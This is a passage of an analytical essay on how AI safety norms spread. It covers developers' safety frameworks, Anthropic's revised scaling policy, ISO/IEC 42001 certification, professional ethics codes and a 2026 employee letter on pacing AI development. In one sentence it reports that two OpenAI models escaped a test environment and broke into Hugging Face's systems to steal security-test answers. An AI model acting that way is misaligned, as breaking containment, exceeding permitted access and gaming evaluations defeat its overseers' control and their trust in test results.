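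The benchmark was deliberately demanding, and other high-risk industries took decades to develop the practices it draws on, so low scores don't show that these companies are unusually careless. SaferAI also had a stake in one result, because it had helped G42, which came third. More importantly, the scores measure documents, so a company that promises a lot scores well even if it does little, and good habits don't make up for a thin framework. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Its draft framework had set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyber capabilities, and the final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds.

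Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to score companies' conduct. Fifteen companies made eight commitments to the US government in 2023, on matters such as testing models, securing their weights and reporting their limitations, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator independently, agreed on 76 per cent of the scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

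The average company satisfied 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI satisfied the most, at 83 per cent, and Apple the fewest, at 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 in another, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores it reports.) Companies did best on labelling AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92 per cent, largely because half of them made no models that generate either and passed automatically.

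Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent, against 41 for everyone else. This is some evidence in favour of industry bodies, but all six members were among the seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. The seventh, Inflection AI, never joined the Forum and scored only 37 per cent. Its low score is weak evidence that membership matters, because Microsoft had hired away most of Inflection's staff in 2024, and a single company isn't enough to separate the effect of membership from that of size.

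The two sets of scores and METR's list of elements can be set side by side:

| Company | Elements in its framework (of 9), METR | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | White House commitments, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | 83% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | did not sign |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | 67% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | 73% |
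| Amazon | 8 | 18% | 67% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | did not sign |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% | 50% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | did not sign |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | did not sign |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | 43% |

The same companies tend to lead on all three measures, but all three depend on what companies choose to publish, so large companies with many staff to write reports will tend to do well. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company did something else that worked against them. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Neither study can show whether a company did anything it wouldn't have done without the commitment.

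### Anthropic's dropped pledge

A better test of internalisation is what a developer does when its own rule is about to become hard to follow. Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. Many people took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment.

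Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. In the first category, the company promises to keep at least its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, which it calls ASL-3. It also promises to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. The most demanding security measures are now recommendations for the industry.

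Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If it paused while others continued, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, the company also admitted that its capability thresholds had worked badly. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the security that the old policy seemed to require might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to make compliance easy, but thought this would betray the policy's intent.

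Karnofsky, who had pressed for the change for about a year, goes further and writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have the security those thresholds required ready by then without stopping development, possibly for years. He also worried that this prospect was distorting the company's judgement of risk, since declaring that a model had crossed a threshold might have forced it to stop.

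Critics thought the pledge was the point of the policy. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* quotes Sarah Myers West, the institute's co-executive director, describing the old promise as one to stop building systems the company couldn't control. Futurism compared the change to OpenAI's drift away from its founding principles. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive says unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", but that is exactly when a promise of restraint would have required a sacrifice.

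The most careful assessment is Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies might weaken their own policies in response. They argued that a pause would have been a credible alarm, whereas a report that admits to high risk and justifies the release anyway will attract much less notice. They also thought that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. They still ended up more favourable than they began, because they considered honesty about constraints better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

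They also point out that the old pledge had an escape clause. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version widened this to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky accepts that the policy still gave the impression of a binding commitment, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

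This case closely fits the earlier model of a firm facing competitors, in which *L* was the business a firm would lose by acting alone and *n* was the share of its rivals that had already adopted the norm. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over every competitor, so *L* is close to zero. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can show they have contained the risk, so *n* is 1. In that case, it will delay until it matches them. It makes no general promise to stop in other situations.

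A developer that had internalised the old pledge in the strict sense would have kept it whatever its competitors did. Anthropic didn't, so the pledge fails the test. But the situation in which Anthropic would have had to pause never arose, so nobody knows what the company would have done. Its defenders can also say that its norm is to reduce catastrophic risk overall, and that a pause would violate that norm if it handed the lead to careless rivals. This position is coherent, but a company that cared only about revenue could make the same decision and give the same explanation, so outsiders can learn very little about *m* from the decision.

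The existing protections are better evidence that a written policy can affect practice. To stop people from getting round its models' safeguards against weapons misuse, Anthropic had to build filters into its products, handle complaints when they blocked innocent requests, decide which customers to exempt and persuade partner companies to run the same filters. That took work from many teams with other priorities. Karnofsky believes the company wouldn't have achieved its current level of protection without something very much like the policy. He is an insider defending a project he worked on, although he also says he isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

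Karnofsky describes something closer to role playing than to conviction. The Responsible Scaling Officer regularly met people from different departments, and teams asked what they had to do to comply. Staff disagreed about whether the security standard covered sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights. Anthropic excluded such insiders in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, on the ground that the threats in question didn't require protection against them. Karnofsky also warns that people who find a rule unreasonable may work hard to satisfy its letter while ignoring its spirit, which resembles the gap between formal rules and actual practice that Meyer and Rowan described.

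Clearer evidence may come if Anthropic gains a long lead. If it then delays a profitable model, calculation will be a poor explanation, but if it finds a reason not to delay, its critics will have a much stronger case. The policy's text may have changed by then, since Anthropic revised it four more times between April and July 2026.

In Version 3.0, Anthropic also suggests that standards-setting organisations and auditors might review developers' safety arguments until governments do. It commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures in its own policy. Like certification of a management system, this review doesn't assess whether the outcome was safe.

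### How a company earns a certificate

ISO publishes standards but doesn't certify anyone. A company that wants a certificate for ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, or ISO 14001, its environmental counterpart, goes through roughly these steps:

1. The company decides which sites or activities the system will cover. It writes a policy, sets objectives and assigns responsibilities.
2. It runs the system long enough to produce records. Its own auditors check whether staff follow the procedures, and senior managers review the results.
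3. It hires an external auditor from a certification body. The auditor first examines the documents, then visits to interview staff and inspect a sample of records.
4. The company corrects any failures the auditor found, and the certification body issues a certificate, normally for three years.
5. The auditor returns for a surveillance visit, usually each year, and carries out a fuller audit before the certificate expires.

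National accreditation bodies check the certification bodies in turn. Certificates carry more weight than the letters that Global Compact members signed, because someone from outside has checked the company. However, the auditor sees a sample on days that the company knows about in advance, and the company chooses and pays the auditor's employer. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, analysed nearly 17,000 factory audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when its customer did. Those audits checked labour conditions, not management systems, but companies that seek ISO certificates also pay their own auditors.

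### What the ISO certificates changed

Certificates can spread quickly for reasons unrelated to what they achieve. In *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (2002), Isin Guler, Mauro Guillén and John Muir Macpherson tracked ISO 9000 quality certificates across 85 countries from 1993 to 1998. They used each country's certificate count and trade with other countries to separate the pressures that DiMaggio and Powell described. Coercive pressure came mainly from governments and foreign multinationals, on which local firms depended for business. Firms also responded to countries they traded with heavily, and imitated countries that competed for the same customers because they held a similar position in world trade.

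These were national totals, so they can't show what any manager was thinking. But they are consistent with suppliers seeking a certificate because their biggest customer wants one or a rival abroad already has one, which they could do without any interest in quality.

Firms often benefit commercially from certification. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel compared adopters of ISO 9001 with similar firms in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. Matching can't rule out that better-run firms were more likely to seek certification. If the benefit is real, though, firms have a commercial reason to adopt the standard, so adoption is weaker evidence that they believe in it.

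ISO 14001 is closer to the case of AI safety, because pollution harms people outside the firm. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,700 American facilities and found that those with ISO 14001 certificates complied better with government environmental regulations. Their statistical model accounted for facilities choosing whether to join, since cleaner plants might have been more willing to apply. They thought the certificate worked because facilities benefited from its good reputation, which gave them a reason to take costly steps they wouldn't otherwise have taken. Outside audits, which the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme at first lacked, help to protect that reputation.

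This result is more hopeful than the one Prakash later reached with Berliner on the Global Compact, whose members improved mainly on inexpensive practices. The obvious difference between the two schemes is that the Global Compact has no auditor. But Potoski and Prakash attribute the improvement to reputation (*r* in the formula), so even a real improvement in conduct needn't mean that managers cared more about pollution.

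For *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007), Olivier Boiral studied nine certified industrial sites in Canada and found that use of the standard was often ceremonial. Staff kept up the documents mainly to show that the organisation conformed, and the system was often remote from daily work. In *ISO 9000: Outside the Iron Cage* (2003), he had found that some employees of certified organisations embraced the quality standard, some complied superficially and others openly resented it. Because a certificate is issued to the organisation as a whole, it doesn't show these differences.

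In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann compared facilities that auditors had certified to ISO 14001 but that had implemented the standard with varying care. They found that facilities that implemented it well had better environmental performance than those that implemented it badly.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose that 40 of 100 certified plants take the standard seriously and each cuts its time in breach of regulations by five days a year, while the other 60 change nothing. The average certified plant then improves by two days. A large statistical study can detect that improvement, but a researcher who visits one plant at random will probably find that its system exists mainly on paper. Potoski and Prakash measured the average effect, Boiral described plants that follow the standard mainly on paper,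 and Aravind and Christmann directly compared such plants with those that take it seriously.

The studies also looked at different outcomes. ISO 14001 requires a firm to identify the environmental laws that apply to it and check whether it complies, so we would most expect it to affect regulatory compliance. American regulators could also inspect the facilities and punish violations, which gave managers a reason to use the system to comply. Interviews about daily work were a harder test. None of the studies measured whether people came to believe in the standard's aims. The most useful evidence on that would come from firms that gave up their certificates, if researchers could see which practices they kept.

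### ISO/IEC 42001 and frontier developers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to AI. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff must assess the risks of the organisation's AI systems and their possible effects on individuals and society, then decide how to treat those risks. An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality, documentation and the reporting of concerns, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out. It must also monitor its management system, audit it internally and correct what goes wrong. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue the certificates.

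ISO/IEC 42001 does not set an acceptable level of risk. One developer might decide that its models must not help a novice at all with a biological weapon, while another might tolerate a little help, and both could qualify for certification if they reached and recorded their decisions properly.

Several frontier developers have certificates. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 that covered four of its services, including Bedrock, through which customers use models from Amazon and other developers. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that an accredited auditor had certified its AI management system. Microsoft's certification covers products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. A certificate for a named product or service gives business customers some assurance about what they are buying, but it doesn't necessarily cover the training of the next model,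 or a model that only the developer's own staff can use.

Even a certificate with a wide scope would leave much unchecked. An auditor can confirm that a company tested a model for dangerous capabilities, recorded the result and had the right person sign it. She can rarely tell whether the testers tried hard enough to draw those capabilities out, and she doesn't repeat the tests or decide whether the company should have released the model.

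Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause shows how narrow the check is. An auditor would check whether the right people had approved the revised policy and whether staff could read the current version. Anthropic's rules require its board to approve changes, and it publishes a record of them. By those criteria the revision looks like a management system working properly, so the company could have dropped the pledge without risking a certificate.

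ISO/IEC 42001 may suit companies that have never thought about AI risk better than it suits frontier developers. A bank that starts using language models might appoint someone to be responsible for them only because the standard requires it, and that person might grow to care about the job. Anthropic and Microsoft had safety teams before the standard existed and had also published their own rules, so an auditor was more likely to point out missing records than to give them a new idea about what they owed the public.

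### The Appia Foundation's plan

The Appia Foundation, a new organisation, proposes to make such assessments more specific. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, announced it on 17 June 2026. Appia's thirteen initial members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Siemens, Ericsson and Mastercard, but not Anthropic or Meta. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it helped found Appia so that third parties could check whether systems conform to standards.

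Appia plans to turn ISO/IEC standards and similar frameworks into criteria that an assessor can apply, rather than write another general standard. One layer of its specifications will contain requirements and guidance, and a second will give assessors test criteria and evaluation guidelines for checking them. The specifications will be public, which avoids one objection to ISO's standards. They will also be modular, so a company will assess only the parts that match its role.

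Companies along the supply chain are supposed to be able to reuse each other's evidence. If OpenAI showed that a model met the module on resistance to misuse, a bank that built a customer assistant on that model could reuse the evidence and assess only what it had added, such as its own instructions and data. That would save money and might give developers a stronger commercial reason to undergo assessment, since thousands of customers could ask for the same proof. One member, Armilla AI, expects shared criteria to help insurers price the risk of AI systems. If insurers charged less for systems that passed, *r* would rise again.

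This could narrow the gap between paper and practice, because test results are harder to fake than procedures. But if the first assessment is too lenient, every company that relies on it inherits the error, and their certificates seem to confirm one another. Once the bank's assistant has access to customers' accounts, it may also behave differently from the model OpenAI tested.

Much depends on who chooses the criteria. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are members of Appia, which will decide how others assess models like theirs, although the Linux Foundation describes it as neutral. These companies know enough to write good tests, but they also have an interest in tests they already pass. The industrial companies and the bank-card network may push for stricter tests, because they must answer to their own customers when a model fails. Drafts of the criteria would show who prevailed, particularly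 if a developer had to change its models or its testing to meet a requirement it had opposed.

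## Professional bodies, codes of ethics and the people who build the systems

A certificate belongs to a company, so an engineer who changes jobs leaves it behind, whereas a doctor who moves to another hospital keeps her licence and its duties. If AI engineers belonged to a similar profession, they might bring safety norms into every company they joined, including companies that had never sent anyone to a standards committee.

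### How professions shape their members

A British doctor spends about five years at medical school and then at least two more working under supervision. The General Medical Council keeps the register of doctors and can strike her off it, which ends her right to practise. By the time she treats patients alone, she has spent years among senior doctors and probably thinks of herself as a doctor first and a hospital's employee second. The licence also protects her when a manager asks for something unsafe, because she could lose her career by obeying, and so could any doctor the manager asked instead.

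Long training doesn't simply pass on ideals. In the 1950s the sociologist Howard Becker and his colleagues followed students through the University of Kansas medical school. The students arrived as idealists but soon concentrated on working out what their teachers would test. Some of their idealism came back as they approached graduation.

Engineering is a mixed case. American states license engineers who have typically completed an accredited degree, two examinations and about four years of experience, and many public works need a licensed engineer's approval. But many states exempt engineers who work on their employer's own products, and most American engineers have no licence. AI research has even less of this structure:

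| | Medicine | Licensed engineering | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Set degree, then supervised practice | Usually an accredited degree, examinations and experience | Often a doctorate, but no required course |
| Licence | Needed to practise | Needed for some work | None |
| Discipline | Regulator can end a career | State board can withdraw the licence | The ACM can expel a member, who can carry on working |
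| Identity | Strong, with a duty to patients | Varies with the job | Often strong as a scientist, less settled on duties to the public |

The last row is a judgement, but there is some evidence that AI developers bring scientific norms into business. For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs from 20 young American companies that used AI. Many of them valued rigorous methods and cautious claims, while their investors and clients wanted bold promises. They dismissed "AI" as a buzzword and admitted using it in their marketing anyway, but tried to keep their technical work rigorous. This is an unusual form of decoupling, because they said they worked more carefully than their advertising suggested. But rigour also helps a product to work, so its survival is weak evidence that developers would keep to norms that stop a company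 from building something.

Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, argues that AI engineers currently take direction from companies pursuing profit, and that the law should require a licence to build commercial AI products. Engineers would write technical and ethical standards for each field and police one another, which would take some control over design away from their employers. Licensing would be difficult in practice because examiners would have to test competence in methods that may be out of date within a year or two. It is also uncertain whether a licensed profession would stand up to its largest employers, a question on which there is evidence from accountancy.

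### Accountants in Alberta

*Theorizing Change* (Greenwood, Suddaby and Hinings, 2002) studies chartered accountants in Alberta, Canada, from 1977 to 1997. They had to belong to both a provincial institute, which licensed, trained and disciplined them, and a national one, which developed common standards. In 1977 accounting firms mostly did audits, tax and insolvency work. By 1997 both institutes had endorsed a much broader role for accountants as business advisers, in firms that could also employ consultants and lawyers.

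Greenwood and colleagues read the institutes' annual reports, committee papers and advertising, and interviewed 25 people. They found that the institutes had not started the change. The largest international firms, which employed about two-thirds of the professionals in accounting firms, were already selling the new services. One managing partner said that if those firms took a particular direction for business reasons, "the Association has to follow".

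The institutes still took about sixteen years to agree. A committee in Alberta recommended the broader role in 1981, but it didn't identify a problem that the change would solve, and its report had no effect. In 1986 a national committee warned that the whole profession faced fundamental change, but it presented the new services as an extension at the edges of the profession's work. Members in small firms were mostly indifferent. When the Alberta institute surveyed its members a few years later, 53 per cent of respondents were increasingly concerned that competition might be overriding professional considerations such as independence.

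The institutes responded by appealing to professional duty, arguing that clients needed broader advice and that accountants' objectivity would improve it. By 1996 they were defining the profession by its objectivity, service and expertise instead of its knowledge of accounts. Under that definition, an accountant could take on almost any advisory work and remain true to the profession.

A professional body can present a commercial change as the right thing to do, and may need to, since the accountants' institutes rarely gave profit openly as a reason. But the largest firms had chosen the change. Their staff also trained in-house and so had the least contact with the institutes' courses, which still concentrated on accounting. Engineers at frontier AI developers likewise learn much of their work from their employers.

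The study follows what the institutes wrote, so it can't show how many accountants were convinced. The large firms also weren't asking anyone to give anything up, because small firms could continue as before. A body that wanted developers to delay a profitable model would have a harder task because it would have to oppose its members' largest employers, which the institutes never tried to do.

The members who worried about independence had reason to. Arthur Andersen, one of the large international firms, collapsed in 2002 after the failure of Enron, an American energy company it audited. In 2000, Andersen had earned slightly more from Enron for consulting and other services than for the audit.

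### Reading the ACM code

The ACM intends its code to serve as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it does. They recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM code was the backbone, saw a short version of it and could open the full text.

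Everyone then considered 11 situations in random order, choosing between two actions or answering "unsure". The researchers had adapted most of the situations from an earlier study and from questions that programmers had posted online. In one, participants had to decide whether to copy company data onto a personal drive so that they could work at home. Another resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected official tests and cut emissions only during them.

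The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for either students or professionals. In the Volkswagen case, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code would have built the test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

This is weaker evidence against codes than it first appears. The control group had also read that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment compared the code with a general reminder rather than with no message. With about fifty professionals in each group, a standard calculation suggests that the study could reliably detect only shifts of around 27 percentage points or more in a decision, and the threshold would be higher after correcting for 11 tests. A code that changed one decision in ten would probably have gone unnoticed. Some decisions also left little room for change, since only one of the 63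 students would have taken the data home.

Participants also reported only what they would do, and they may act differently under pressure from a manager. Reading a page or two of a code is very different from seven years of medical training. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that handing engineers a code will transform their decisions, but it barely tests whether belonging to a profession could.

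McNamara and colleagues suggest that connecting a decision to a notorious case may work better than teaching principles. Nineteen students recognised the Volkswagen story, and none of them would have built the software. Those who didn't mention the story were significantly more willing to build it. However, students who follow such news may have cared more about ethics to begin with.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with engineers at a frontier developer. Research on other occupations is mixed. In 2010, Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño pooled some thirty years of studies and found that having a code made no detectable difference to unethical choices once they allowed for other features of the organisation, but that enforcing one was associated with fewer such choices. The ACM can enforce its code only against its members, and its harshest penalty is expulsion.

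### Impact statements at NeurIPS

Conferences have more power over researchers, who need publications to advance their careers. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required every paper to include a broader impact statement covering ethical aspects and possible consequences for society.

Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos analysed a sample of 300 of these statements. Authors raised subjects such as privacy, bias and the environment, but differed greatly in how specific they were and in whom they expected to deal with any harm. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all the accepted papers and concluded that conferences needed to give authors clearer guidance and better incentives. An author could comply by writing a paragraph of generalities, and had little to gain from telling reviewers exactly how someone might misuse the work.

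NeurIPS stopped requiring impact statements in 2021. It still encouraged authors to discuss negative impacts, and added a checklist, ethics guidelines and ethics reviewers. David Liu and colleagues studied 231 statements from 2021 and found that authors varied in how far they thought they could prevent harm themselves and how far they left it to others.

Dropping a rule can be a good test of whether people have internalised it, but the result here is very hard to interpret because the new checklist also asked about negative impacts. An author who wrote a thoughtful statement in 2021 may have learned to care about the question, or may have wanted an easy answer for the checklist. The ICML conference later required impact statements, but authors who felt that no consequence needed highlighting could paste in a ready-made sentence without thinking about their paper.

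A scheme at Stanford University came closer to persuasion. Researchers applying for certain AI grants had to describe the risks of their projects and discuss them with a panel before receiving the money. Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported that the panel considered 41 proposals in the first year, and that 58 per cent of the researchers they surveyed thought the process had influenced their project's design, though these researchers were judging a process that controlled their funding. Still, unlike a form, the panel could reply to vague answers.

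Neither scheme reaches much of the work at frontier developers, who can keep a training method secret and don't need university grants.

### Turning ethics into a design process

The IEEE tried to reach engineers while they were designing products. In 2016 it released a first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long set of principles and recommendations for autonomous systems, followed by a first full edition in 2019. The principles include respect for human rights, transparency and accountability. They are too general to guide an engineer's daily work, and the same initiative led to a series of standards meant to be more practical.

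IEEE 7000, published in 2021, sets out a process for finding ethical problems early. A team describes how people will use the system and whom it will affect. It then asks which values the system could support or damage, using prompts from moral philosophy about consequences, duties and character. The team ranks those values, turns them into requirements and checks that the design meets them. For example, a team building a chatbot for teenagers might worry about loneliness and require the chatbot to suggest a break after an hour.

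This is a better setting for learning than the ACM experiment because a team has to argue about its own product for weeks. But it is a process standard, so a team can complete every step and still rank the user's welfare below engagement.

Evidence of use inside companies is limited. In 2019 Ville Vakkuri and colleagues studied five companies developing AI and found a gap between academic discussion of ethics and what the companies did. Their study predates IEEE 7000, and no frontier developer appears to have published an account of building a model with the standard. The standard's process suits general-purpose models poorly because it starts from how people will use a system, and these models have thousands of uses, many of which their developers discover only after release.

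### Motives and outside constraint

In *On the Promotion of Safe and Socially Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Seth Baum criticised research on AI governance for concentrating on what he called extrinsic measures. These are constraints and incentives, such as laws or funding conditions, that induce developers to build beneficial systems whether or not they want to. Baum considered intrinsic measures, which make developers want to build such systems, at least as important, partly because developers' attitudes can determine whether extrinsic measures succeed. For example, engineers who agree with a rule's purpose may report a loophole that engineers who resent the rule might exploit.

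A constraint can also change people's attitudes. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, and they kept doing so after the centres abolished the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini attributed this to parents having started to treat lateness as something they could buy.

The earlier model treated a firm's inner commitment, *m*, as separate from the outside reward, *r*, but the two interact if a penalty can reduce *m*. Suppose all rivals have adopted the practice, and the more committed firm has *m* = 5, *r* = 4 and a cost of 3. A new penalty raises *r* to 7, but resentment lowers *m* to 2. The total is still 9, so the firm's behaviour seems unchanged. When nobody is watching, however, *r* drops to zero, and the firm now abandons a practice it would previously have continued, because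 its commitment of 2 no longer covers the cost of 3.

Constraints don't always have this effect. The entrepreneurs whom Winecoff and Watkins interviewed generally welcomed privacy regulation, which fitted their belief in personal autonomy. They had more mixed views of American approval procedures for medical devices that use AI. These views are consistent with Baum's argument, though start-ups may also like privacy rules for commercial reasons. A standards body that wants developers to accept a rule would do well to explain the rule's purpose to the engineers who have to follow it, even if the rule will be compulsory.

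### From the engineer to the employer

If professional training or a good argument convinces an engineer to accept a safety norm, she can influence her company by choosing where to work, refusing a task, resigning or organising with colleagues.

It is hard for a developer to keep refusing alone. McNamara and colleagues note that Volkswagen's software engineers objected to their managers about the software that evaded emissions tests, but did not report it to the authorities. A licensing board with power over their careers might have made staying silent riskier for them than reporting it.

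Collective refusal has changed a company's conduct at least once. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen reportedly resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The staff had no way to make that pledge permanent, and Google removed it in February 2025.

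Resigning is a sacrifice, so it is fairly good evidence of conviction. Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable systems, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products. He took his skills and norms to Anthropic, a competitor. That may have strengthened Anthropic's safety work, but OpenAI lost a senior internal critic. If the people most worried about safety leave first, those who stay will on average be less worried, and managers will hear fewer objections.

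### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement about the speed of AI development that soon had more than 1,200 signatories. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

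The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and said they didn't want a pause, only the option of one, with a third party to support it.

The statement resembles professional conduct in some ways. People from rival companies spoke together, relied on their expertise and claimed to be acting for the public. An earlier letter shows a similar loyalty across company lines. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their employers to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on AI. The employees were in effect defending a competitor's position, because Anthropic had ruled out using its models for domestic mass surveillance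 or for weapons that act without human control.

But no professional body seems to have taught the July signatories their norm. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement. The statement doesn't appeal to the ACM's code or the IEEE's principles. Several leading signatories had worked on AI safety for years, and others were responding to recent events. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a security test. As with the students who remembered Volkswagen, a specific incident may have influenced the signatories more than general principles did.

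The signatories also agreed on less than their number suggests. The Decoder reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to reacting in panic during a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, a smaller developer, valued the statement because it made the possible need for coordination common knowledge, and he wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily.

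Signing was also easier than stopping work. Biologists went further in 1974, when a committee led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments on recombinant DNA until they understood the risks. Researchers largely complied, although no licensing body could make them. Most of them worked in universities, though, and didn't have to justify the delay to investors. The AI signatories wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked for tools that would apply to the whole frontier. In the earlier model, such tools would push the share of rivals following the norm towards 1, so even a company with modest convictions could support it.

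Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the letter, so it was not a case of staff overruling their employers. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI agreed with potentially pacing development, Anthropic was glad to see broad agreement, and Meta declined to comment. Junior staff could therefore sign knowing that some of their leaders approved, but some still withheld their names. When the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on 28 July, in *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of its 1,134 signatories were anonymous. They may have feared their employers or wanted to avoid publicity.

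OpenAI did take one costly step around this time, pausing its own model training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the pause. He could have acted from conviction or from fear of another break-in, and the breach explains the decision more directly than the letter does.

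Norms may now be moving from developers towards standards bodies. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, has called for an international standards body to help set protocols for new models. According to Gold, Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea. If governments create the body, its first members will probably include people who signed the letter, who will have little to learn from it about why the speed of development matters. It could be more useful to their colleagues who didn't sign.

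Staff influence depends heavily on how hard employees are to replace. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees reversed a board decision by threatening to leave together, although they did so to bring back a chief executive, not to enforce a safety rule. Such threats may become less effective as AI takes over more of employees' work. Nolan reports that Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code added to its own software. A developer that needs fewer engineers can more easily let objectors leave, and unless a licensing rule requires a qualified person's signature, it can carry on without one.

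## Industry bodies in which competitors police one another

After an accident, a developer's competitors have their own reasons to object, and the developer can't fire them as it could an objecting engineer. Most people don't know enough about reactors or chemical plants to tell a careful owner from a careless one, so an accident at one company damages trust in its competitors too.

Investors seem to expect this. In December 1984, gas from Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value*, Walter Blacconiere and Dennis Patten (1994) found that shares in 47 other chemical companies fell too, but fell less if the company had already published more about its environmental record.

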